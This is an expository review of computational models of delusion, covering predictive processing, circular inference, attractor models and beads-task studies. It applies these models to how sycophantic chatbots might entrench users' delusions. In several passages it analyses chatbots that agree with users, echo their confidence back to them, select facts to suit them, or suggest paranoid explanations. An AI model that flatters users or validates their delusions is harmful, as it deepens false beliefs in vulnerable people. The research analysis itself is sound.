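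One way to reconcile these views is to place the two faults at different levels of the hierarchy. Lincoln and colleagues describe a proposal by Philipp Sterzer and others (2018) in which weak priors at low levels make perception unstable, and the brain compensates by giving more weight to high-level beliefs. If one of these is a delusion, it then shapes what the person perceives. Another approach separates the two faults in time, with an uncertain phase in which the belief forms and a later one in which it dominates. (A further family of models has signals reverberating between levels, so that the brain in effect counts the same evidence more than once.)

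Some recent studies of people prone to psychosis support a difference between high-level and low-level influences. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026) reports that these people relied more on explicit cues about what they would see, a high-level influence, and that the low-level influence of what had come before was also altered. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* (2024), the more psychosis-prone participants held on more to the beliefs they formed first, and their pupil responses tracked conflicts between belief and evidence less closely. If people who are only prone to psychosis already have strong high-level priors, those priors may not be just a late effect of delusion.

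Evidence about hallucinations is harder to interpret. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) cites several studies in which people prone to hallucinations gave more weight to expectations they had learned during the task. However, *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) treats a strong prior as slow learning from new evidence, and models with this change alone did not meet its criteria for a promising explanation. These findings may not apply to beliefs that people state and defend in conversation.

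Harding and colleagues are also dissatisfied with simply adding strong high-level priors to the theory. Some patients describe a delusion as a sudden revelation, which is hard to explain as the result of many small corrections. And a theory that allows priors to be weak or strong wherever needed may be compatible with any result.

Harding and colleagues' alternative adds a fast route from an observation to a conclusion, learned from past experience. When a drawer in a horror film opens to reveal a bread knife, viewers know at once that something terrible will happen. Someone who applied the same shortcut in a friend's kitchen would normally correct the conclusion, because they know that kitchens contain bread knives. If that knowledge has lost its weight, the sinister conclusion stands. The brain then stores it as the starting guess for similar situations. A chatbot that endorsed the sinister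 conclusion would remove one chance of correcting it and might help make it a habit. Harding and colleagues call their proposal preliminary, and they had not yet tested it with a formal model of delusions.

### What agreement does at each stage

The effect of agreement depends on how settled the belief is. Suppose the woman in the earlier example has noticed so many odd coincidences that she no longer knows what to think about her neighbors. Her estimate of how closely they are watching her is 50, with a precision of only 1. She asks a chatbot, and its reply suggests 90. If she also gives the reply a precision of 1, her estimate rises to 70.

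If she has come to believe firmly that they are watching, with an estimate of 90 and a precision of 9, a reply that suggests 90 produces no prediction error and leaves her estimate unchanged. But it makes the belief more precise, because under this rule the reply's precision is added to the belief's. After ten such replies the precision is 19. The table shows the effect of a reply in each case, with a disagreeing reply suggesting 10.

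| Belief before the reply | Precision of the belief | Reply | Belief after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | Agrees | 70 |
| 50 | 1 | Disagrees | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | Agrees | 90 |
| 90 | 9 | Disagrees | 82 |
| 90 | 19, after ten agreeing replies | Disagrees | 86 |

Ten agreeing replies halved the effect of the next objection without raising her estimate. Measuring only her estimate would therefore miss the chatbot's influence. The calculation treats the ten replies as independent, so their effect would be smaller for someone who took into account that they came from the same source.

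If the main fault is that low-level errors get too much weight, agreement matters most in the unsettled state. The woman is looking for an explanation of the coincidences, and the chatbot agrees that being watched would explain them. Once she accepts this explanation, she expects further coincidences, and they stop troubling her. Lincoln and colleagues found that several theories give a role to the relief of having an explanation, which makes the belief rewarding whatever its content.

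An explanation that isn't delusional can bring the same relief. If the woman has hardly slept for a week, the chatbot could explain that exhaustion can make ordinary events seem significant, which would also account for her experiences. The table shows that disagreement moves an unsettled belief as far as agreement does, so disagreeing can do the most good while the belief is unsettled, which is also when agreeing can do the most harm.

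If the main fault is that high-level priors get too much weight, agreement protects the belief more than it creates it. Lincoln and colleagues describe a theory, from Corlett and others, that even being reminded of a delusion can help maintain it. Recalling a memory makes it briefly open to change before the brain stores it again. In this theory, misplaced prediction errors bring the delusion to mind without contradicting it, so the brain stores it more strongly each time. The theory was not about chatbots, but nightly conversations with an agreeable chatbot would also bring the delusion to mind often without contradicting it.

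The account so far treats the chatbot's reply as a signal with a certain content and reliability. That may be incomplete if paranoia involves a specific problem in how people understand others. Corlett and others have argued that paranoia comes only from general responses to uncertainty. In reply, *Pseudo-approaches lead to pseudo-explanations* (Razavi, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that these responses are important but disputes that they are the only cause. If social processes matter too, the effect of agreement could depend both on how accurate the user thinks the chatbot is and on whether they see it as an ally.

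### Where the idea comes from

Parrott's main objection is that prediction error explains why someone gives up an ordinary belief but not why they adopt a delusional one in its place. He gives the example of a man who always spends his summer holiday in Spain but one year finds it too expensive and goes to Greece instead. The price explains why he did not go to Spain, but not why he chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Similarly, a strong prediction error might explain why a woman stops believing that the person in front of her is her mother. She could still conclude that her mother has changed her appearance or that she herself has a brain injury, or she could draw no conclusion at all.

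A Bayesian model can hide this gap because the modeler has to list the hypotheses at the start. Coltheart and colleagues' example has only two, and one is that the person is a stranger. But the psychologist Cordelia Fine and others have called delusional explanations "nonstarters", meaning that most people would not consider them. Two-factor theory has the same gap, since its second fault explains why someone keeps an idea but not how the idea occurred to them. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, Parrott proposed that people with Capgras delusion consider more things possible than other people do.

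Parrott now offers three ways in which the list of hypotheses might become abnormal. A filter that usually removes absurd hypotheses could fail and leave too many. The person could stop adding hypotheses too early and have too few, which would make each one seem more probable. If all hypotheses are equally probable, each has a 5 percent chance on a list of 20 and a 10 percent chance on a list of 10. Or a very strong prediction error could discredit every hypothesis on the list and force the person to start again. Parrott admits that in all three cases the delusional hypothesis gets onto the list only if the person thinks of it, and that none of the three explains why the person would.

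Bongiorno and Corlett (2024), in *Delusions and the Predictive Mind*, defend predictive processing against both parts of the objection. They argue that suspending judgment may not be workable for someone in that situation, and that abnormal prediction errors may make the more ordinary explanations unavailable. They also distinguish three ways a person could acquire the idea, all based on experience in a broad sense. This lets predictive processing explain more, but it also makes the content of a delusion depend on a person's particular experiences, which the general theory does not predict.

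A conversation with a chatbot is one such experience. A chatbot could fill Parrott's gap by offering its own interpretations, but not merely by agreeing with the user, who would already have had the idea. For example, someone who reports a crackling sound in the wall and asks what it might be could receive a list that includes hidden microphones. Until then, that explanation may have had a probability of zero for them, which no evidence could have raised. If the chatbot then develops this one idea at length, the user may also think of fewer alternatives, which would fit Parrott's proposal that some people consider too few.

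A suggestion would be even more powerful if people automatically believe what they perceive and can only reject it afterward, a view that Bongiorno and Parrott call "Spinozan" in *Delusions and Empiricism*. Applied to delusions, the view is that merely entertaining an idea is enough to produce belief. Bongiorno and Parrott note that it would still have to explain why the person does not later reject the idea when the evidence is against it. An agreeable chatbot might be part of the explanation, because it gives the user less reason to reject the idea.

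But people had delusions about impostors and hidden persecutors long before chatbots existed, so chatbots cannot be the general answer to Parrott's question. They could be the answer in a particular case, and the transcript would give some evidence by showing whether the idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's replies.

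## Circular inference and self-sustaining beliefs

Whatever its origin, a delusional idea can last without new evidence if the person mistakes the idea's effects for support. In theories of circular inference, this happens because the brain counts the same signal more than once, and in attractor accounts, through a cycle of belief, feeling and action. A chatbot that repeats a user's idea back to them seems to create a similar loop outside the head.

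### Counting one signal several times

Suppose Anna has read something that makes an idea 60 percent likely, which is odds of 3 to 2. She tells Robert, who knows nothing about it and adopts her odds. If Robert then tells Anna that he finds the idea 60 percent likely, and she treats this as independent evidence, her odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. To prevent this, Robert should leave out whatever he learned from Anna, which here is everything. Bouttier, Leclercq and colleagues (2024) use these two characters in *A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* and suggest that people normally make a similar correction, since we tend to tell friends things they don't already know.

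When people share a belief, they can leave out what the listener told them, but the idea can still return through a mutual friend. Bouttier and colleagues simulated a network of 200 people who all made this correction. Most of them became at least 99 percent confident in one answer, even though the information they received from outside was too weak to favor either.

Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève had already proposed, in *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013), that the same thing can go wrong inside the brain. Sensory evidence travels up the brain's hierarchy and expectations travel down. An expectation that has just come from the senses adds nothing new, so inhibitory signals normally cancel it on its way back. If inhibition is too weak, the brain can mistake returning sensory evidence for prior knowledge, so that people come to expect what they see. Jardri and Denève call this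 an ascending loop. In a descending loop, the brain mistakes a returning expectation for sensory evidence, and people perceive what they already expected. They argue that such loops can lead the brain to learn "unshakable" causal links between unrelated events.

Suppose a woman hears her neighbors laugh as she walks past. She had no opinion about whether they talk about her, and the laugh alone makes the odds 3 to 2 that they do, so she should be 60 percent sure. In the formula that Jardri and colleagues later used, a returning signal contaminates both the upward and the downward stream, so if the signal from the laugh returns once at full strength, the brain counts it three times. The odds become 27 to 8, and she is 77 percent sure.

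Counting evidence more than once differs from giving it too much precision. For a yes-or-no question like this one, trusting the laugh completely would leave her only 60 percent sure. She would have to count it again to become surer.

In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) looked for this sign of over-counting in 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 matched healthy people. In each of 240 trials, participants were given a prior in the form of two baskets, whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. The baskets then disappeared, and participants saw the mix of red and black fish in each lake as evidence. They rated how sure they were about which lake the fisherman's red fish came from.

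The patients were more confident overall, and small differences in the fish between the two lakes changed their confidence more than Bayes' rule allows. A model with loops described the answers much better than one that only gave the prior and the evidence different weights, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Ascending loops were stronger in patients than in healthy people, but descending loops did not differ between the groups. Patients also gave the baskets less weight, possibly because they had more trouble remembering them.

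Among the patients, stronger ascending loops correlated with more severe positive symptoms, such as delusions (correlation 0.61) and hallucinations. Stronger descending loops correlated with negative symptoms such as emotional withdrawal, and both kinds of loop correlated with disorganized thinking. This supports the view that delusions come from overweighting evidence rather than priors. But the pattern is tentative, because the study had 25 patients and tested many correlations, some of which were barely significant. A later study with a different task, *Taking others into account* (2021), also found that circular inference described patients' answers best, but there, over-counting of direct experience correlated with most negative symptoms as well as most psychotic ones.

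The evidence is weaker for people who are delusion-prone but have no diagnosis. Across all 50 participants, ascending loops increased with scores on the Peters Delusions Inventory, but the correlation was not significant among the healthy participants alone. The loop model fitted healthy participants' data better than rival models did, so some over-counting may be normal. *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* describes a small amount of looping, especially descending, as a common property of the human brain.

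### How acting on a belief strengthens it

In *Everything is connected*, Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) model delusions as attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into and return to after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. They use active inference, a form of predictive processing in which the brain infers both what is happening around it and what it is doing, including mental acts such as deciding to distrust someone.

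The simulated person plays 250 rounds of a card game. In each round, an adviser recommends blue or green, and the person decides whether to trust the advice, picks a card and learns whether it was correct. The person then judges whether the adviser was trustworthy in that round. Every decision to distrust makes distrust more habitual, whether or not it led to a good result. The habit then affects belief, because in this model a person who decides to distrust the adviser also infers that the adviser is untrustworthy.

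A simplified calculation shows how the habit can outweigh the evidence. Suppose the person starts with two imaginary past decisions to trust and two to distrust, then distrusts ten times in a row. The tally is now 12 to 2, so they put the odds that the next adviser is untrustworthy at 6 to 1. That adviser gives good advice. If the person thinks the game's feedback is 90 percent reliable, this evidence favors trustworthiness by 9 to 1, and they conclude that the adviser was probably trustworthy. If they think the feedback is only 75 percent reliable, the evidence favors trustworthiness by 3 to 1, and they still conclude, at odds of 2 to 1, that the adviser was untrustworthy.

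In one of the paper's simulations, the advisers were mostly untrustworthy for 125 rounds and mostly trustworthy for the rest. A simulated person who thought the feedback was 75 percent reliable kept distrusting the good advisers for most of the second half, though without much certainty, and had recovered by the end. When Adams and colleagues gave this person a slightly negative mood, the false belief became nearly certain and lasted. In the model, distrust makes anger more likely, and a person who expects to be agitated is more likely to choose distrust, so belief, habit and feeling reinforce one another.

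Adams and colleagues simulated 972 people with varied model settings, and 31 met their criteria for delusion, which required false judgments to be frequent, confident and usually followed by another false judgment. No single setting was enough to cause a delusion. Without feelings in the model, delusions were about a third as common. Mood mainly determined what the false belief was about, with a negative mood leading the simulated people to distrust good advisers and a positive mood leading them to trust bad ones.

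To simulate an antipsychotic drug, the researchers reduced each person's confidence in their own choices of action once that person had made ten false judgments. They chose this confidence because dopamine may encode it, and antipsychotics block dopamine receptors. The number of deluded people fell from 31 to 5. Their habits did not weaken but had less influence on their beliefs, so evidence could change their minds again. If dopamine does encode this confidence, antipsychotics could work in this way.

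A user could form a habit of trusting a chatbot in the same way, though Adams and colleagues did not model chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a private theory every night, and decides each time to believe the answer, repeats the mental act of trusting it. Reliable feedback seldom follows, so there is little to outweigh the habit. Outward action may also affect belief. Adams and colleagues suggest that going to a café every day could itself teach a frightened person that it is safe. By the same reasoning, Allan Brooks's discovery may have seemed more real to him because he acted as if it were real when he wrote to experts about it, even though hardly any of them answered.

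### Getting out of a stable false belief

The equation that Ghosh and colleagues use for a flattered user's belief also has attractors. For a user with no initial leaning, and with the user's own tendency to return to neutral set at a standard rate, it simplifies to

rate of change of *H* = *aH* − sinh(*H*) − *E*

*H* is the log of the odds the user gives the delusional view, so it is 0 when the user is 50 percent sure. *aH* is the chatbot's feedback. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(*H*), is the pull back toward neutral, which grows slowly at first and then steeply. *E* is steady outside evidence against the delusion.

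The critical value of *a* here is 1. Above it, the belief settles at one of two points, separated by a barrier at 50 percent. Solving the equation gives the amount of evidence needed to move the belief from the delusional side to the other.

| Feedback strength (*a*) | Belief settles at | Steady evidence needed to dislodge it (*E*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 93% | 1.63 |

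From the first row to the last, confidence in the belief rises by only 9 percentage points, but the evidence needed to overturn it increases fivefold. A user's stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it would be to change their mind.

Evidence that is too weak has only a temporary effect. At a feedback strength of 2, evidence of 0.8 lowers the belief from 90 percent to 84 and holds it there, but the belief climbs back when the evidence stops. Evidence of 1 lowers the belief to about 8 percent. If the evidence then stops, the belief settles at 10 percent, because the chatbot's feedback now supports the ordinary view. If the evidence stops before the belief falls below 50 percent, the belief climbs back.

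A delusion-prone user who finds the idea more plausible to begin with can get stuck in the delusional state at a lower feedback strength. If the belief would settle at 40 percent without a chatbot, the delusional state does not exist until the feedback strength reaches about 1.7. If the belief would settle at 10 percent, it must reach about 3.1.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend making chatbots use highly trusted sources, but this fails if the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user. In their equation, a factual sycophant's evidence changes direction with the user's belief, so it adds to the feedback instead of opposing it. Flattery with a strength of 0.8 could not trap a neutral user by itself, but if selected facts add 0.4, the total is 1.2 and two stable states appear. This addition grows with the weight the user gives to the chatbot's citations.

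Ghosh and colleagues have not fitted the model to data. Nobody knows what feedback strength a real conversation has, or how much a brother's phone call would count as evidence. The equation also assumes that a user left alone drifts back to their ordinary view, so in the model the belief fades once they stop using the chatbot. This assumption may fit a recent belief such as Brooks's better than an established delusion. In Adams and colleagues' model, the habit would remain after the conversations ended.

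### Loops in the brain and loops in conversation

Bouttier and colleagues, who include both originators of circular inference, compare the brain's loops to echo chambers in social networks and use much the same mathematics for each. They mention chatbots only as a way of spreading fake news faster, so the comparison with a chatbot that repeats a user's idea is an extension of their argument, though a natural one. The user counts the repeated idea as new information, as Anna does when she listens to Robert.

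If both loops operate, they compound each other. The woman who heard her neighbors laugh might tell a chatbot how sure she is that they talk about her. The table covers the case in which the chatbot repeats her own level of confidence back to her once and she mistakes it for an independent opinion.

| | Signal counted once in the brain | Signal counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60% | 77% |
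| Chatbot returns her view | 69% | 92% |

In the last case she has counted one laugh six times. No experiment has tested whether the effects combine like this, and one finding suggests they may not fully combine. In *Taking others into account*, 35 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 healthy people guessed the color of the next marble from a jar. Participants saw eight marbles of their own and the choices of four other people (Simonsen, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2018, *Integration of Sensory and Social Information During Decision Making in Schizophrenia*, an earlier summary of the experiment). Patients over-counted their own marbles but gave too little weight to other people's choices, and both tendencies were stronger in patients with more severe symptoms.

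If a chatbot's reply counts as another person's opinion, it should have less effect on these patients than on healthy people. If the woman gives the reply half its weight in log-odds, she ends up 86 percent sure instead of 92. But the finding may depend on the task. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* describes another experiment, in which patients with schizophrenia had to combine the direction of someone's gaze with information from cards, and relied more on the gaze. Neither experiment involved an adviser who repeated the participant's own view.

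Unlike a loop in the brain, a chatbot also adds arguments, examples and facts, some of which may be true and new to the user. Users who discounted everything that resembles their own idea would therefore discard some real evidence. But they can at least test the chatbot by raising the opposite view in a new conversation, whereas nobody can inspect the signals in their own brain.

In folie à deux, one person takes on the delusion of someone close to them. Beasley (2026), in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, calls this a "horizontal" loop between two people and circular inference a "vertical" loop within one brain, and regards the two as complementary. In the model, isolated people give each other so much weight that outside information hardly counts. Beasley suggests that an always-available chatbot could play a similar part for an isolated user but leaves this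 for others to test. A conversational loop also requires influence in both directions, which *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds in real chat logs.

The two explanations differ most in what they imply about recovery, because a user can stop using a chatbot but cannot switch off a loop in the brain. Beasley predicts that someone who has taken on another person's delusion will recover quickly after separation if only their attention had shifted to that person, and slowly if long contact has changed their underlying beliefs. The model also predicts that separation alone will not help if each person has an independent illness. For a user who got the idea from a chatbot, these predictions give some hope that stopping would be enough. But a sycophantic chatbot more often repeats the user's own idea. The user is then like the person who had the delusion first, and Beasley's model gives little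 reason to expect that person to recover after separation.

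## How people prone to delusion weigh evidence and advice

Some theories of delusion predict that people prone to delusion give new evidence too much weight, and others that they give it too little. Psychologists have mostly tested this with neutral puzzles, such as guessing which jar a bead came from, so that nobody's delusion influences the answer. Patients with delusions perform differently from healthy people on these puzzles, but members of the public with many delusion-like ideas, who far outnumber the patients, differ from other people much less and perhaps not at all.

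### The beads task

In the beads task, the participant sees two jars, one with 85 pink beads and 15 green ones, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter then hides the jars and shows beads one at a time, supposedly drawn at random from one jar but actually in a fixed order. After each bead, the participant can name the jar or ask for another bead. *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?* (Ross, McKay and colleagues, 2015) describes the classic study that first compared people with delusions to others on this task. The people with delusions decided after fewer beads. Researchers call this jumping to conclusions, and they usually apply the label to anyone who decides after one or two beads.

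The label is a little harsh, because a few beads can be strong evidence. A pink bead is about 5.7 times as likely to come from the mostly pink jar as from the other (85 divided by 15), so one pink bead makes that jar 85 percent likely, two make it 97 percent likely and three 99.5 percent. Bayes' rule doesn't determine when to stop drawing. That depends on the penalties for making a mistake and for drawing another bead, and the usual task has neither. A harder version uses jars with a 60:40 split, where each bead multiplies the odds by only 1.5, as each reply does for the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model. Passing 97 percent then takes nine more beads of one color than of the other.

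*Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 55 studies of patients. People with psychosis saw about 1.4 fewer beads than healthy people before deciding which jar the beads came from (roughly half a standard deviation). About 48 percent of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, compared with 29 percent of healthy people. They also decided sooner than people with other mental health problems, so being unwell does not explain the difference by itself.

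The link with delusions in particular is weaker. Among people with psychosis, those with current delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than those without, and haste was barely correlated with the severity of delusions (about −0.1, not significant). Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017) found stronger evidence for a link in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, which compared more narrowly defined groups. Patients with schizophrenia but no current delusions were no hastier than healthy people, while patients whose delusions came from other illnesses were as hasty as deluded patients with schizophrenia.

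Most of the underlying studies were weak. Dudley and colleagues calculate that 31 of the 33 studies in their main comparison had too few participants to detect even a medium-sized difference, and only three of the studies they reviewed kept the experimenter unaware of who was a patient. One of the largest later tests, reported in *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* (Pytlik, Soll and colleagues, 2020), found no significant difference. It gave 300 patients and 51 healthy people a version in which a fisherman catches colored fish from one of two ponds. After one or two fish, 53 percent of the patients had decided which pond it was, a typical rate, but so had 41 percent of the healthy people. How quickly patients decided was not significantly related to how firmly they held their delusions. Because the study included so few healthy people, its data are compatible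 with anything from no difference to a threefold difference in the odds of deciding that early.

### Delusion-prone people without a diagnosis

Ross and colleagues obtained the raw data from nearly every study that had given people both the beads task and the Peters Delusions Inventory. In 23 general-population samples totaling 1,754 people, those who scored higher on the inventory drew slightly fewer beads. The correlation was −0.10, so the scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how many beads people drew. A decade later, Doherty, Weber and colleagues (2025) combined 42 studies and 7,604 people in *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* and found no meaningful relationship overall or in any subgroup. People with current delusions were still hastier as a group than the general population.

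So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, tested all three groups in one study in Hong Kong. They classified people as delusion-prone if they had no psychiatric history and answered yes to at least 8 of the inventory's 21 questions.

| | Patients with delusions (28) | Delusion-prone public (35) | Other members of the public (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion-like beliefs reported | 7.1 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
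| Beads drawn, 85:15 jars | 1.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Decided after one or two beads, 85:15 jars | 93% | 20% | 53% |
| Beads drawn, 60:40 jars | 2.3 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| Decided after one or two beads, 60:40 jars | 79% | 9% | 25% |

The delusion-prone group was, if anything, the most cautious. It made fewer quick decisions than the other members of the public, though the difference was significant only with the 85:15 jars. The patients did decide hastily. With the 60:40 jars, 64 percent of them decided after a single bead, when they had only a 60 percent chance of being right.

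In the first row of the table, the delusion-prone group reported more delusion-like beliefs than the patients did, so the number of such beliefs cannot be what made the patients hasty. This may explain why the inventory predicts haste so poorly. The kind of belief may matter more. *Jumping to Conclusions Is Associated with Paranoia but Not General Suspiciousness* (Moritz, Van Quaquebeke and Lincoln, 2012) reports an online study that gave 1,899 people in Germany a paranoia questionnaire and one of two fishing tasks. Haste was related to ideas closer to psychosis, such as detecting coded messages in the press, but not to ordinary suspicions, such as that people might be making negative comments about you. A questionnaire that mixes the two kinds could hide the relationship.

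### Why people decide early

Hasty people may be too sure of their conclusions, or they may be willing to decide while still unsure. One of Moritz and colleagues' fishing tasks could distinguish these possibilities because it asked people both how likely each lake was and whether they were ready to decide. People with very high paranoia scores gave lower probabilities after the first fish than people with normal scores, yet they decided sooner. In an earlier experiment modeled on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, patients with schizophrenia settled on an answer when they were as little as 54 percent sure, compared with 70 percent for healthy people. This differs from Jardri and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that patients were more confident than the evidence justified.

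Some participants may have misunderstood the task or not cared about it. In So and Kwok's study, six of the 28 patients named the wrong jar in the 85:15 version. But 26 of the 28 had decided after one or two beads, and the first two beads were both orange. At least four patients therefore seem to have seen only orange beads and chosen the mostly black jar. It is hard to call this jumping to a conclusion, because the beads pointed to the other jar. Across studies, though, confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation. Dudley and colleagues found that the difference between patients and healthy people was larger when participants had practice or several trials, with an odds ratio of 6.7 compared with 3.0.

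Weaker memory and reasoning may also contribute. The review *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* links haste to lower working memory capacity. Ward and Garety (2019), in *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, note that in some studies adjusting for intelligence removes the link between haste and delusions, but they caution that this adjustment may be inappropriate when the groups really differ in intelligence. Thinking style may also play a role. *Delusional Ideation, Cognitive Processes and Crime Based Reasoning* cites work in which people's tendency to question their intuitions predicted how many beads they drew, while delusion-like ideas did not.

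The setting of a test can also affect how quickly people decide. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* (Klevjer and Pfuhl, 2023) compared results from 336 Norwegian students. On the ordinary beads task, students tested alone were less likely to decide after one or two beads than those tested in groups, although they were also the only ones paid to take part. If a researcher tests patients in one setting and healthy people in another, part of the difference between them could come from the setting. Klevjer and Pfuhl report that only three of the 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly described their testing conditions.

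Haste could thus be a cause of delusions, a side effect of illness, or both. Moritz, Wille and colleagues, in *On the multi-causal nature of jumping to conclusions in psychosis*, consider the matter unresolved. They suggest this may be why treatments aimed at such biases reduce psychotic symptoms more than they reduce the haste itself. Dudley and colleagues knew of no study that had followed hasty but healthy people to see whether they later developed delusions.

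### Keeping an interpretation that no longer fits

The beads task measures how soon people stop gathering evidence, and another task measures how they respond to evidence against their first impression. Participants read an ambiguous statement, then two more that clarify it, and after each one they rate how plausible several interpretations are. For example, the first statement might say that a man is climbing through a window at night. "He is a burglar" seems plausible, "he has locked himself out of his own house" less so, and "he is practicing for the circus" absurd. The second statement says he is cursing himself for forgetting his keys, and the third says his dog runs up to greet him.

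Researchers call the burglar a lure, an interpretation that seems attractive at first but turns out to be wrong. *Belief Inflexibility and Cognitive Biases in Anorexia Nervosa* explains one way to score the task, which is to subtract the average of the lure's second and third ratings from its first. Someone who rates the burglar at 7, then 4, then 1 scores 4.5. Someone who rates it at 7, then 6, then 5 scores 1.5, and the lower score indicates more bias against disconfirmatory evidence.

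Mclean and colleagues combined eight studies of this bias and found more of it in patients with schizophrenia who had current delusions than in those without. Ward and Garety call the difference small and caution that some of the studies may not have been designed to test for it. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, graded the quality of the evidence for each comparison as poor or poor to moderate, mainly because the samples were small and the estimates imprecise. In the general population, a few studies have linked the bias to scores on the Peters Delusions Inventory, and studies of students with traits resembling mild schizophrenia have had mixed results.

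People who show this bias may be making less use of all later information, rather than defending their first idea as the bias's name suggests. Mclean and colleagues found that patients with delusions were also slower to raise their ratings of the true interpretation as support for it grew, and that they rated absurd interpretations as more plausible than other people did. Ward and Garety describe another study, which included 43 patients with delusions. Ratings of lures and true interpretations rose and fell together closely enough to reflect a single ability to use evidence, which was weaker in severely deluded patients. If this is right, a person who resists a brother's objections might also be less influenced by a chatbot's supporting arguments.

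Patients show much stronger resistance when asked about their actual delusions. According to Ward and Garety, about half of patients will not accept that they could be mistaken, and only about a quarter can think of another explanation for their experiences. Samson and colleagues rate the evidence linking this inflexibility to conviction as moderate to high in quality, with a medium to large effect. But they warn that the measure overlaps with the symptom. Someone who is completely convinced of a belief is unlikely to agree that it might be wrong, so the two scores are bound to be related.

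### Hasty and immovable

A patient who decides which jar the beads are coming from after seeing only one seems very responsive to evidence, yet the same patient may keep a delusion for years despite contrary evidence from relatives and doctors. Nicholas Furl, Max Coltheart and Ryan McKay have called this combination the paradox of delusions.

Ward and Garety suggest that people prone to delusion decide early and rarely reconsider because they lack slow, deliberate thinking. They reach a conclusion through fast, intuitive thinking and keep it because they don't stop to review it or imagine an alternative. This explains both tendencies, but not why contrary evidence, which a person can also take in quickly and intuitively, doesn't change their minds just as quickly.

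In 2019 Seth Baker and colleagues reported a beads experiment whose results seem to reverse the usual ones. They gave patients with schizophrenia and healthy people money that participants could lose by drawing beads or naming the wrong jar, so they had a reason to consider when to stop. Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads than other patients, even if they were taking no medication. They also relied more on beliefs formed from the first few beads. After adjusting for the severity of delusions, the researchers found that patients as a group still drew fewer beads than healthy people, and that drawing fewer beads was related to lower socioeconomic status.

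A simplified rule shows how anchoring on early evidence could lead people to draw more beads. Suppose that with 85:15 jars a person gives the first bead its full weight, the second half as much, the third a quarter, and so on. Two pink beads make this person 93 percent sure of the pink jar and three make them 95 percent sure, but no number of pink beads can make them more than 97 percent sure. Someone who wants to be nearly certain will therefore keep drawing. If the first bead is pink and all the rest are green, this person will never come to favor the green jar, because the combined weight of the later beads never exceeds the weight of the first.

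Baker and colleagues' results suggest that the two traits have different causes, which could explain the paradox. Haste would come with the illness and its circumstances, while reliance on early beliefs would come with the delusions. But this explanation rests on one experiment and conflicts with Mclean and colleagues' finding that haste is specific to people with current delusions. Some of the disagreement may be due to the use of money, since mistakes cost participants money in few earlier studies.

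Another experiment suggests that beliefs can change too easily. In 2018 Rick Adams and colleagues analyzed two datasets, of 80 and 167 people, who gave a probability after each bead. Patients with schizophrenia changed their estimates too much when a bead contradicted the earlier ones and too little when it agreed with them. Their answers were also more random. Adams and colleagues attribute both patterns to unstable attractors: the brain's networks settle less firmly into any one state, so a surprise or chance activity can tip them into another. People with other psychiatric illnesses showed the same pattern while they were unwell but not after they recovered, so it may be a sign of acute illness more than of delusions.

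This looks like the opposite of a bias against disconfirmatory evidence, but both findings could be right, because Adams and colleagues compared patients with other people, whereas Baker and colleagues compared more deluded patients with less deluded ones. The age of the belief may also matter. A person could easily be swayed from an opinion about a jar, which is seconds old and has nothing depending on it, and still not give up a delusion that may have years of habits and feelings behind it.

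Neutral puzzles may therefore reveal little about how people reason about their delusions. In *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia*, Romero-Ferreiro, Susi and colleagues (2022) made the task a little more lifelike by replacing beads with happy and angry faces from two villages. They compared 30 patients who had delusions with 32 healthy people. With an 80:20 split, both groups' estimates were further from Bayes' rule for faces than for beads. Overall, the patients' estimates were further from Bayes' rule than the healthy people's, by 0.7 points on a 10-point scale with the 80:20 split and by 0.93 points with a 60:40 split.

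### Advice from other people

A chatbot's reply is closer to advice than to a bead, because its value depends on who gives it and why. In the marble experiment from the previous section, patients with schizophrenia gave too little weight to other people's choices. Experiments on paranoia suggest this is partly because they expect others to mislead them.

Andreea Diaconescu and colleagues developed a game in which an adviser knows more than the player and sometimes has a reason to mislead. The player must work out from the results whether the adviser is currently being helpful. Katharina Wellstein, Diaconescu and colleagues (2020) gave a version of the game to 151 people from the general population who had either very high or very low scores for paranoid ideas. They told some players that bad advice might reflect the adviser's intentions, and others that it might result from the rules of the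 game. When the rules could explain the bad advice, the high scorers relied less on advice than the low scorers did. They were also more likely to think that the adviser had misled them on purpose and meant it personally.

Daniel Hauke and colleagues (2024) used a similar task with 18 patients in a first episode of psychosis, 19 people at high risk of psychosis and 19 healthy people. The patients and the high-risk people adapted less well when the adviser's helpfulness began to change more often. A model in which people see their surroundings as increasingly unstable best fitted the patients' responses, and patients who saw more instability tended to have more severe symptoms. The groups were small, and the high-risk people varied a good deal.

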